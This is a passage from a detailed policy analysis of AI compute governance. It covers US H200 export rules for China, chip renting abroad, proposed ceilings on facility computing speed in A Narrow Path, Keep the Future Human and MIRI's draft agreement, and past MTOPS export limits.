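| Capacity by location, end of 2026 (projected) | 5.3 million | 38 million | 14% |

The two ownership rows count only the five largest US cloud companies, including chips they keep abroad. The projection divides a world stock of 53 million by each country's share of the capacity added since 2022. The estimate for smuggled chips is very uncertain, and its full range would put the ratio at the end of 2025 between 10% and 19%.

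If the projection is right, the ceiling would be 3.8 million H100-equivalents and China would be about 1.5 million over it. BIS would have to refuse every H200 license, and China could still stay above 10% because refusing sales would not reduce Huawei's output. The ceiling would also rise in proportion to the US stock, so the rule would preserve the American lead without capping the world's total.

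### Volume conditions on the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the limit when it took effect on January 15. Officials previously refused licenses for chips like the H200 by default. They now consider each application individually if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X also qualifies for this review.

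The exporter must certify that its shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of its shipments of the same chip to US customers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* compares the shipments by total TPP, which gives the same result as counting units for a single model. The exporter must also show that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users.

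TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that US officials still refuse by default to allow shipments to China from outside the United States. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips to the United States first, where it pays a 25% tariff and an independent laboratory tests a sample from each batch. This lets the government count and inspect the chips before they reach China.

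*Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the 50% condition would permit sales equal to about 900,000 H200s. The post compares this with 390,000 H200-equivalents from Huawei in 2026, an average of several forecasts by CNAS, a Washington think tank. On those numbers, sales up to the limit would more than triple China's supply for the year. Epoch AI expects more from Huawei, about 880,000 H100-equivalents, in which case such sales would double China's supply.

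### Ceilings for each company

Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported in March that officials were discussing a further limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company, with purchases of AMD's MI325 counting toward the same ceiling. According to a longer version of the story in The Edge Singapore, total sales could still reach a million chips, an upper bound that officials had set earlier. Actual sales would probably have been much lower, because reaching a million would have taken 14 companies buying nearly their full allowance, and a few technology giants had submitted most of the applications.

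A company limited to 75,000 chips could still have trained a large model. That many H200s, networked together and running at 40% of peak speed, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 39 days. The limit would have had more effect on how many experiments the company could run at once and how many customers it could serve.

The January rule does not cap the number of chips each company may buy, though BIS can add conditions to each license. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that US licenses apparently allowed up to 100,000 chips per company. The US government had approved ten buyers by May, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. If all ten had that limit, they could buy up to a million chips in total, which matches the upper bound in the Bloomberg report.

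### What reached China

Liang and Hsiao write in *H200 exports to China point to controlled easing in US semiconductor policy* that Nvidia reportedly planned to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February 2026. But in early February Nvidia was still negotiating with the US government over the customer checks required for a sale to ByteDance. On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports". Quaggin (2026) notes in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that these included chips sent to Hong Kong, which US export law treats as part of China.

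ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans for more, but she gave no reason. As of December 2026, Nvidia can still apply for licenses under the January rule but is not shipping the chips.

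AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, put the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong at about 600,000. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 chips at an illustrative price of $30,000 each. Kessler had also said in July that hardly any had arrived. Nvidia or its distributors may still have owned most of the stored chips, or the estimate, which came from two unnamed people, may have been too high.

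### Beijing's own limits

China's government has restricted H200 purchases more tightly than Washington has. Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) describes a plan, first reported by The Information, to let the largest AI companies import fewer than 200,000 of the chips in total, less than half of what they had requested. The companies could use the chips only for training on public data, and would have to run inference on Chinese processors. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, a tenth of what their US licenses apparently allowed, and Beijing had still not approved bulk imports.

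Chinese demand for H200 chips exceeded supply. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $110,000 per chip) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing was willing to accept the shortage to reduce its dependence on American technology.

Chinese companies have also turned to weaker American chips. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which US rules allow, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. If each card were a fifth as fast as an H100 (an illustrative figure), together they would match more than 600,000 H100s, which is the problem Moolenaar warned about.

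Chips smuggled into China add to the total but don't appear in any license. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025 is almost nine times the proposed ceiling for one company. The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation in the United States. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China. At $30,000 each, $12 billion would buy 400,000 chips, which is an upper limit on the number diverted, not an estimate.

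### Should the United States sell?

US officials argue that selling chips to Chinese companies keeps them using American technology. Kessler said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the January rule that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Moolenaar agreed that sales can prolong China's reliance on US hardware, but he thought that selling China chips even moderately better than its own would help its military and help its AI developers compete with American ones. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, Huawei does not plan to release a chip close to the H200 until late 2027, so sales in early 2026 could have closed a gap of almost two years.

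Beijing's conduct in 2026 suggests that buying American chips would not make China give up on its own chips. The government allowed H200s for training, where Huawei's chips are weakest, and reserved inference for Chinese processors, a policy Trivium China calls a "just enough" approach. This undermines the case for selling, since China was taking what it needed without becoming a dependable customer. The policy also prevented the large influx of chips that opponents of sales feared in 2026, though Beijing could change that quickly by letting in 600,000 H200s that are in Hong Kong.

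### Renting chips abroad

A limit on purchases does not restrict what a company can rent. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a license to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). But a Chinese company could legally rent chips owned by a Malaysian company without a license. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

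ByteDance expected to lease 628 MW in Malaysia by 2027, which would hold roughly 360,000 to 450,000 H100s, five or six times the proposed ceiling of 75,000 on purchases. Moolenaar's 10% ceiling also would not have counted these chips, because it covered only chips that China made or bought. But he also proposed applying the technical threshold for exported chips to those rented from US cloud companies, and requiring the companies to log each job and block attempts to train frontier models.

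The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses renting through the sale of the chips. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced AI chips needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center supplying "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 H100s

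At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The threshold therefore allows ordinary business use but prevents companies from training a frontier model at one site. Morrison Foerster notes that data centers count as one if their operators network them to share work as a unified whole. Several unconnected sites could each stay below the threshold, but they would be more useful for inference than for training.

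A data center's owner may also need a license if it starts supplying Chinese customers above the threshold after the chips have been sold, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters most to operators who want to buy more American chips.

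Operators must identify the companies using their chips, including any indirect Chinese ownership, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) and Johnson. Enforcement depends on these checks, which are harder than checking a shipment because a customer can change without any chip moving.

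## Ceilings on the computing speed of a single facility

The threshold in the November rule applies only to data centers that serve companies from China and other embargoed countries. Two proposals would limit computing speed for everyone, in FLOP/s, and also cap each training run. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and coauthors, is a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. *Keep the Future Human* (2025) is an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who sets out his limits in the chapter *How to not build AGI*.

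*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal would both ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* would also ban computing speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s and require a license for speeds above 10^17 FLOP/s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Aguirre would set the ceiling at 10^20 FLOP/s and require developers to report any model that runs faster than 10^18 FLOP/s. He also endorses *A Narrow Path*, but thinks it would take more political will because it would put all frontier development under a single international body.

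### Buildings, clusters and running systems

Koopmanschap and Barten list *A Narrow Path*'s ceiling as a limit on processing speed but do not specify whether it covers a building or a cluster. If it covered only clusters, a company could fill one building with many separate clusters, each just under the limit.

Aguirre's ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to a single running AI system. The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* define the system's speed as the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. A company could therefore own a much faster data center if no single system running there exceeded the ceiling.

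The 10^27 FLOP cap is also broader than an ordinary per-run cap. It covers all the computation behind an output, including the training of any larger model that supplied training data and the computation done while the system runs. If an AI agent ran at 10^20 FLOP/s and each step built on the last, it would use up the 10^27 FLOP in 116 days, unless a person made a significant change to its input before then. Aguirre's limits would thus restrict models that improve their answers by "thinking longer", which a cap on training alone would not.

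However, a limit on running AI systems does not directly limit how fast a company can train a model. To limit training speed, Aguirre relies on controls built into the chips. Any tightly networked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep operating. By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chips.

### The shortest time for a forbidden run

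A ceiling on the speed of clusters would give inspectors time to catch a forbidden training run. The shortest time in which a developer could finish one is

time = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization)

The table assumes 40% utilization and allows between 1,000 and 1,750 watts of facility power for each H100.

| Peak speed | H100s | Power | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
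| 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | 0.1–0.18 MW | 7.9 years | 790 years |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 1–1.8 MW | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | 10–18 MW | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 100–175 MW | 2.9 days | 289 days |

Without a speed ceiling, Colossus 2 could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 24 days if its 1.2 million H100-equivalents worked as one cluster, so inspectors would have to watch it almost continuously. Inspectors who visited a cluster of 10^19 FLOP/s once a year would find a forbidden run of that size no more than an eighth complete, whereas a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s could start and finish one between visits.

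The lower ceiling would also restrict legal training. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* describes runs longer than a year as unlikely under current conditions. In a year, a cluster at the ceiling in *A Narrow Path* could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so a developer limited to one cluster would reach only about 13% of the 10^27 FLOP that the plan allows.

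Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively concealed them. A facility with 10,000 would need 7.9 years to complete 10^27 FLOP, and one with 100,000 would need 289 days, which would give whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more time to find them.

Better algorithms would shorten these times. Suppose the computation needed for a given result fell by a factor of three each year, the slowest rate in the range Barnett cites. A violator with a 10^19 FLOP/s cluster could wait two years, then match the result of a 10^27 FLOP run done today by training for ten and a half months. The total delay would be 2.9 years instead of 7.9.

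A government that openly abandoned the ceiling would still have to bring its chips together. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, xAI took 122 days to complete its first large cluster, Colossus, which had over 100,000 H100s, though one to two years is more usual. Even at xAI's pace, building such a cluster and then performing 10^27 FLOP on it would take more than 13 months.

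### The largest facilities of 2026

Colossus had reached Aguirre's figure of 10^20 FLOP/s before either proposal's 2025 text appeared. The table below compares the two ceilings with the total speed of four current sites. The estimates for New Carlisle and Abilene are deliberately low because they are based on 1,750 watts per H100-equivalent, and newer chips need less power.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Compared with 10^19 FLOP/s | Compared with 10^20 FLOP/s |
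|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1.2 million | 120 times | 12 times |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 590,000 | 59 times | 5.9 times |
| Abilene, Texas | 470,000 | 47 times | 4.7 times |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 | 8 times | 0.8 times |

If the ceiling in *A Narrow Path* covered whole sites, all four would be illegal. Their owners would have to shut down most of the chips, or all but 1% of them at Colossus 2. If it covered clusters, the owners could keep the chips and divide the networks instead. That would cost much less, but inspectors would need to check the cabling inside each building.

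Aguirre's proposal would not make any of the sites illegal, but their operators would need regular permission to use any large cluster and could not give one AI system the full computing power of the three American sites. Horinger would probably fall below the speed limit, though the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate, 141,000 H100-equivalents, would exceed it.

### Numerical precision and faster chips

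A limit in FLOP/s is ambiguous unless it specifies the precision of the numbers. A ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s could mean 100,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers or 50,000 working on 8-bit ones.

Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with roughly 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which would cost about $5 million. These counts match only if the H100s use 16-bit numbers and the B200s use 4-bit ones. At the same precision, a B200 is only about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so 1,000 H100s are equivalent to about 440 B200s.

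Total processing performance (TPP), which already accounts for bit length, would remove most of this ambiguity. At 16-bit precision, 10^20 FLOP/s is 1.6 billion TPP, almost exactly what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a country import after doubling its quota. Aguirre would leave the details to a standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. That body would also have to decide whether the ceiling applies to peak or actual speed. At 40% utilization, performing 10^20 operations per second takes 250,000 H100s.

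As chips get faster, the rules would cover smaller and smaller installations. Aguirre acknowledges that the system could eventually cover individual GPUs. If chips doubled in speed every two years (an illustrative rate), a single chip would reach 10^18 FLOP/s about 20 years after the H100. The licensing threshold in *A Narrow Path* is already lower than the speed of one standard Nvidia rack, which is about as fast as 180 H100s.

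Regulators could raise the thresholds to keep up with faster chips, but the shortest possible time for a forbidden run would fall by the same factor. Raising the 10^19 ceiling tenfold would cut that time from 7.9 years to 289 days.

### Several buildings working as one

Ten clusters of 10^19 FLOP/s could complete 10^27 FLOP in 289 days if they worked on it together without losing speed, and a hundred could do it in 29 days. A ceiling on each building's computing speed would therefore also need limits on the links between buildings.

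A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report large computing clusters. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that this requirement covered single data centers capable of 10^20 FLOP/s with fast internal networks. Fenwick warned that new methods of training across several sites might let developers build frontier models without triggering it. Epoch AI also expects that developers who can't extend their training runs further might spread training across more data centers.

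Aguirre's definition largely avoids this loophole, because it counts every computation that contributes to an output, wherever it happens. But it is harder to check than a limit on buildings, because inspectors can't see from outside which computations contributed to which output. Enforcement would depend on records from the chips or, as Aguirre also suggests, on chips that can connect only to others on an approved list.

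Capping the computing speed of each facility could also make chips harder to find. If the world's stock reaches 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, owners would need 5,300 sites to keep each one at or below 10^19 FLOP/s. Each would need about 8 MW if its chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2. For comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had only 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW.

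That is just below the size at which a data center is reliably recognizable in satellite images. A classifier built by researcher Joshua Clymer identified every data center above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment unusual for a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container. The ceiling would work better if authorities already had a record of where every chip was.

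### Large AI services and scientific computing

If half of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 were serving customers, a limit of 10^19 FLOP/s per site would require splitting them across 87 sites. OpenAI could run inference this way, but it would cost more than using a few large campuses.

The effect of Aguirre's ceiling is less clear because it depends on how speed is measured. If each conversation counted separately, hardly any would come near 10^20 FLOP/s. But under an approximation suggested in the appendixes, a model's speed is that of the whole cluster running it. OpenAI's service to its customers would then run at almost nine times the ceiling, unless the company divided it among at least nine separate clusters. The ceiling would restrict large teams of AI agents more if they share their results, because the whole team's work could count toward one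 output.

Scientists would probably prefer a limit on AI systems to one on facilities. A supercomputer with 20,000 H100s would be twice as fast as *A Narrow Path* allows, and the limit would apply even if researchers used it only for weather forecasts. AI chips are much slower with the 64-bit numbers that many scientific simulations need, so scientists could not use all the speed counted toward the ceiling. Aguirre's ceiling would exempt such simulations because they don't produce AI outputs, but the machine would still need regular permission to run.

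### Replies from the authors

Aguirre expects objections about privacy and surveillance. He replies that the rules would affect only a few large companies, that the governor would not see their data or models, and that anyone could inspect the monitoring software. He concedes that a country's government would gain a lot of control over computing, but prefers this to governments merging with AI companies and controlling the most powerful models themselves. His claim that the rules would affect only a few companies is convincing for the 10^20 ceiling, but less so for the 10^18 threshold, which a buyer could reach with a few million dollars' worth of chips.

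Aguirre writes that a computing limit "would not be a useful one for very long" if better algorithms cut the computation needed by the most capable AI systems by a factor of 2.5 each year, as they have for image recognition. An international agency could lower the limits, and governments might eventually have to regulate AI by its capabilities or risks instead. He argues that even a temporary limit would gain valuable time.

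A reader of *A Narrow Path* raised the same weakness, objecting that monitoring large data centers would not easily stop progress in algorithms. The plan partly addresses this by banning AI systems that improve other AI systems. When another reader called the ban too onerous, the authors replied that it would cover only systems produced by mathematical optimization, not software written by people. The reader answered that this still included nearly every useful AI system, such as ChatGPT. Human researchers could still improve algorithms under the ban.

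ControlAI, the campaign group behind the plan, does not think limits on facilities are enough. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour oppose a US ban on new data centers because it would not directly address the risks from AI. They want governments to prohibit superintelligence itself.

To limit the benefits lost to a speed ceiling, Keep the Future Human proposes combining narrower AI components into powerful systems that people can control. The ceiling would still apply to each combined system as a whole, because components that contribute to the same output would share a single allowance of 10^20 FLOP/s.

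## The 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft agreement, published by its Technical Governance Team in November 2025, sets a far lower limit than *A Narrow Path* or Aguirre's essay. Clusters with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would be legal only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s run at about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, less than a sixth of the speed at which *A Narrow Path* would require a license. Scher and colleagues put the chips' price in 2025 at about $500,000.

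In an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher (2025) gave an earlier version of the limit, eight H100s. The published draft doubled it to 16, but would let the agreement's technical body lower it back to eight.

### Why 16 chips

The cluster limit protects the ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. If unmonitored clusters are slow enough, nobody can use one to break the ban in a practical length of time. At 16-bit precision and 50% utilization, 16 H100s perform

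16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s

and would therefore need

10^24 ÷ (7.9 × 10^15) ≈ 1.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years.

Scher and colleagues give two years because they assume a violator would use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Two years is the better figure for judging the limit, since the agreement counts each 8-bit operation as a full FLOP.

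The same cluster would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Above that level, developers would have to report a training run and get it approved, so an unmonitored cluster could carry out some of these runs without approval. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained at that scale have so far looked harmless.

The limit gives less protection against the misuse of existing models. People could keep using them, but could not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further, an amount 16 H100s can perform in 73 days. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them.

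Better algorithms would also weaken the limit. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the largest safe cluster would shrink from 16 H100s to 0.6 of an H100 in three years. The agreement therefore restricts research into algorithms too, but the chip limit would do little to enforce that restriction, because about two-thirds of the innovations covered in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* needed less computing speed than 16 H100s provide.

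### The case for a higher limit

The limit looks extreme compared with the number of chips AI developers use. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts the book's limit of eight GPUs with the tens of thousands in a frontier training run. The largest runs known in 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about 1,000 years. Those runs did not cause a catastrophe, so a critic could reasonably ask why the limit has to prevent much smaller ones. Even if algorithms had become ten times as efficient, a violator with 64 H100s would need 25 years to match the largest runs.

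The two sides reach different limits mainly because they want to prevent training runs of different sizes. MIRI's ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the critic's figure. It is also a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk, and a hundredth of the threshold for a "frontier" model in California's SB 53.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends the low figure on the grounds that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. MIRI expected an agreement to take effect one or two years later, by which time 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model. It also thought existing models might already be close to some dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research. The paper compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where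 the right response is to brake.

This is a good argument for setting the ban below the largest existing runs, but it doesn't show that 10^24 is a better choice than 10^25. MIRI says it is not committed to 10^24. If negotiators chose 10^25, the same two-year margin would allow unmonitored clusters of 160 H100s.

### What counts as a cluster

Under the agreement, chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if their owner has networked them to work together. Few internet connections outside data centers are that fast, so the networking test should not affect people at home. The location test is stricter. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit in the same building, even if nothing connected them.

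In April 2026 MIRI added a limit of 1,280 GB on a cluster's accelerator memory, which is the amount in 16 H100s. A cluster now needs monitoring if it exceeds either the speed limit or the memory limit. MIRI made the change because of concern about training spread over many small sites, according to its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026).

The change also affects legitimate owners. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB for an H100, so the new definition lowers the limit from 16 H200s to nine. A laboratory with two eight-chip H200 servers, exempt under the old definition, would now have to register them.

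The definition also needs to be clearer about which memory counts. It limits "accelerator memory", but MIRI's explanation refers to high-bandwidth memory, which ordinary graphics cards don't have. A company with a room full of such cards could be over the limit if all accelerator memory counts, but not if only high-bandwidth memory does.

### Declaring and moving the chips

Article V would give each country 120 days to find its larger clusters, list them and bring them into declared facilities. The list would include each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Each country would update its list at least every 90 days. The article suggests inspectors be able to reach any site from an airport with scheduled international flights within 12 hours. If a country had too many sites to monitor, the technical body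 could tell it to use fewer.

Moving chips would require the body's approval and at least 14 days' notice from the country. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so owners could not hide chips by reporting them as scrap.

In the search described in Appendix D, governments would require owners to report their clusters, then compare the reports with sales records from chip designers and server makers. They would interview data center technicians, inspect suspicious buildings and watch the black market, including repair shops. They could also pay owners to hand over their chips. In the August talk, Scher said that small data centers would be much harder to find than large ones, and hoped that most companies would obey a reporting law.

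The appendix has a slower timetable than Article V. Authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. They would have two years to find the rest, which contradicts Article V's 120-day deadline. Two years is more realistic, but a cluster of 99 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP about six times in that time. Starting with the largest sites would still bring most chips under monitoring quickly, because relatively few facilities hold most of them.

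### Ownership and permitted use

Owners would keep their chips. Large data centers could stay where they are, with inspectors and monitoring equipment added. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move them into larger facilities and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Governments could buy the chips instead, or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved them. The US government might use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation.

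Scher and colleagues want the chips in known places because current chips are not secure enough for inspectors to rely on remote monitoring. They cite an estimate that secure monitoring features built into chips would take two to five years to develop. Once these features existed, owners might no longer need to bring their chips together.

Companies could keep running existing models, including the versions of ChatGPT available when the agreement began. Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to let officials review their code and data and use only approved methods. They would also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, even above 10^24 FLOP.

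To check how owners used their chips, inspectors would rely on cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work. If they could not be confident that a facility was following the rules, its operator would have to switch the chips off.

### Finding clusters from outside

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of such an agreement into three problems: preventing forbidden work on monitored chips, making sure new chips reach monitored facilities, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the first two to remain manageable even if the limit on unmonitored clusters is very low. Inspectors can cut power to a facility they no longer trust, and governments can track new chips or, as a last resort, halt production. Hidden chips become much harder to find as the limit falls, because smaller sites are hard to tell apart from many ordinary buildings.

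If nobody is trying to hide a facility, outside detection mostly works down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that, it becomes much less effective as the cooling equipment becomes less distinctive. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A site with 100 can use a type of packaged air conditioner found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

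Electricity records provide a second clue, because data centers draw nearly constant power day and night. But cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines do too, and a site with its own generators may not appear in the records.

The table compares these signs with the time each cluster would need for a forbidden run, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization.

| H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Signs visible from outside | Registration target in Appendix D |
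|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very large power supply and cooling plant | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Unusually large cooling plant for the building | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Chillers like those on a hospital | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Ordinary air conditioning | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Nothing distinctive | Year 2 |

The smallest cluster that outsiders can find fairly reliably is therefore about 600 times as large as the agreement's limit. A cluster of 5,000 H100s falls in this gap and could complete a forbidden run in less than two and a half days.

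Raising the limit to 10,000 H100s would close the gap but make the training ban much harder to protect. In two years, a cluster of that size could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the largest runs known in 2025. To keep the two-year margin, the agreement would have to allow training runs of up to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* makes roughly this choice. MIRI instead accepts a limit that is hard to check, and admits that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

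Scher and colleagues also rate how well each search method would work. They don't count on satellites or power monitoring to find clusters of 100 chips or fewer. To check another country's clusters of 16 chips, they rely most on mandatory reports, sales records, black market monitoring and whistleblowers. It is unclear why they rate sales records as very useful to foreign inspectors, who might see only samples, but only somewhat useful to a country's own authorities, who would see them all.

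These methods should find most clusters in companies and universities, which usually buy from normal dealers and employ people who could report a violation. They would be less effective against smugglers or a government hiding its own chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for after investigators had traced all the owners they could. That is a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster, though hiding so many chips in one place would be very difficult.

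If governments could track every new chip, they would have to do this search only once. Hidden chips would also wear out. At the 9% annual failure rate from Meta's Llama 3 training, about half would fail within seven years. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their figure of 10,000 is based on a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

### Universities, small firms and hobbyists

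Hobbyists would rarely reach the cluster limit. By MIRI's estimate of an H100's capacity, matching 16 H100s would take roughly 50 to 160 ordinary PCs. The rule on moving chips could affect more people, because Article V requires notice and approval for "any planned transfer of AI chips" and the agreement's definition of AI chips includes GPUs. Taken literally, that wording could cover the sale of a single used graphics card. The aim seems narrower, though, because the notes to the article call only for reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent.

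The limit would affect universities much more. MIRI compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Because chips in the same place count together, three research groups with one eight-chip server each could exceed the limit by sharing a building. They would probably have to send their servers to a monitored data center and work on them remotely. Every supercomputer would need monitoring too, including those used to forecast the weather, though inspectors could use lighter methods at sites unlikely to be used for training AI.

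The approval rule for training could be a greater burden than moving the chips. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so one of 10^22 FLOP would cost about $10,000, which many research groups could afford. A group planning a larger run would have to wait for inspectors from two governments. It also couldn't use the run to test a new training method that the technical body hadn't approved.

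Small firms that rent chips would notice little change if they only ran existing models. A firm that kept more than 16 H100s in its own offices, perhaps to protect confidential records, would have to move the chips. It could not spread them across several offices to stay under the limit, because Article V forbids splitting clusters to avoid monitoring.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledge these drawbacks in *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. They argue that a limit set too low would hamper only "a few people" with interesting projects, while one set too high would kill everyone. That phrase leaves out the university groups and small companies that would need permission for a $10,000 training run, though it may fairly describe private individuals with more than $250,000 worth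 of chips.

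## Past US limits on supercomputer size and chip bandwidth

US export law has restricted exports based on the size and connections of computers before, though no government has tried a limit like MIRI's. In the 1990s, the law capped the speed of computers that American companies could sell abroad without a license. In October 2022, it restricted exports of AI chips based partly on how fast they exchange data. Officials wrote both rules to keep military computing from rival countries, and both times buyers or manufacturers found ways around the thresholds.

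### Ceilings on exported computers

In 1991 the Commerce Department began using MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to decide which computers needed an export license. MTOPS measures a computer's theoretical peak speed, which can differ a lot from its speed on a particular task. By 2002 the ceiling for China was 190,000 MTOPS, or 1.9 × 10^11 operations per second. One H100 performs about 5,000 times as many operations per second, though on shorter numbers.

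GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a review by Congress's audit office, describes the system in force from January 1996, which sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licenses. Tier 2 countries, in Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe, needed a license for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, where civilian buyers needed a license for computers above 7,000 MTOPS and military buyers needed one from 2,000 MTOPS. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and Libya, could buy almost nothing.

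The government kept raising the ceilings, as the figures for tier 3 show.

| Date | Ceiling for civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| Just before August 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| Just before January 2002 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The ceiling rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the ceiling nearly a thousandfold.

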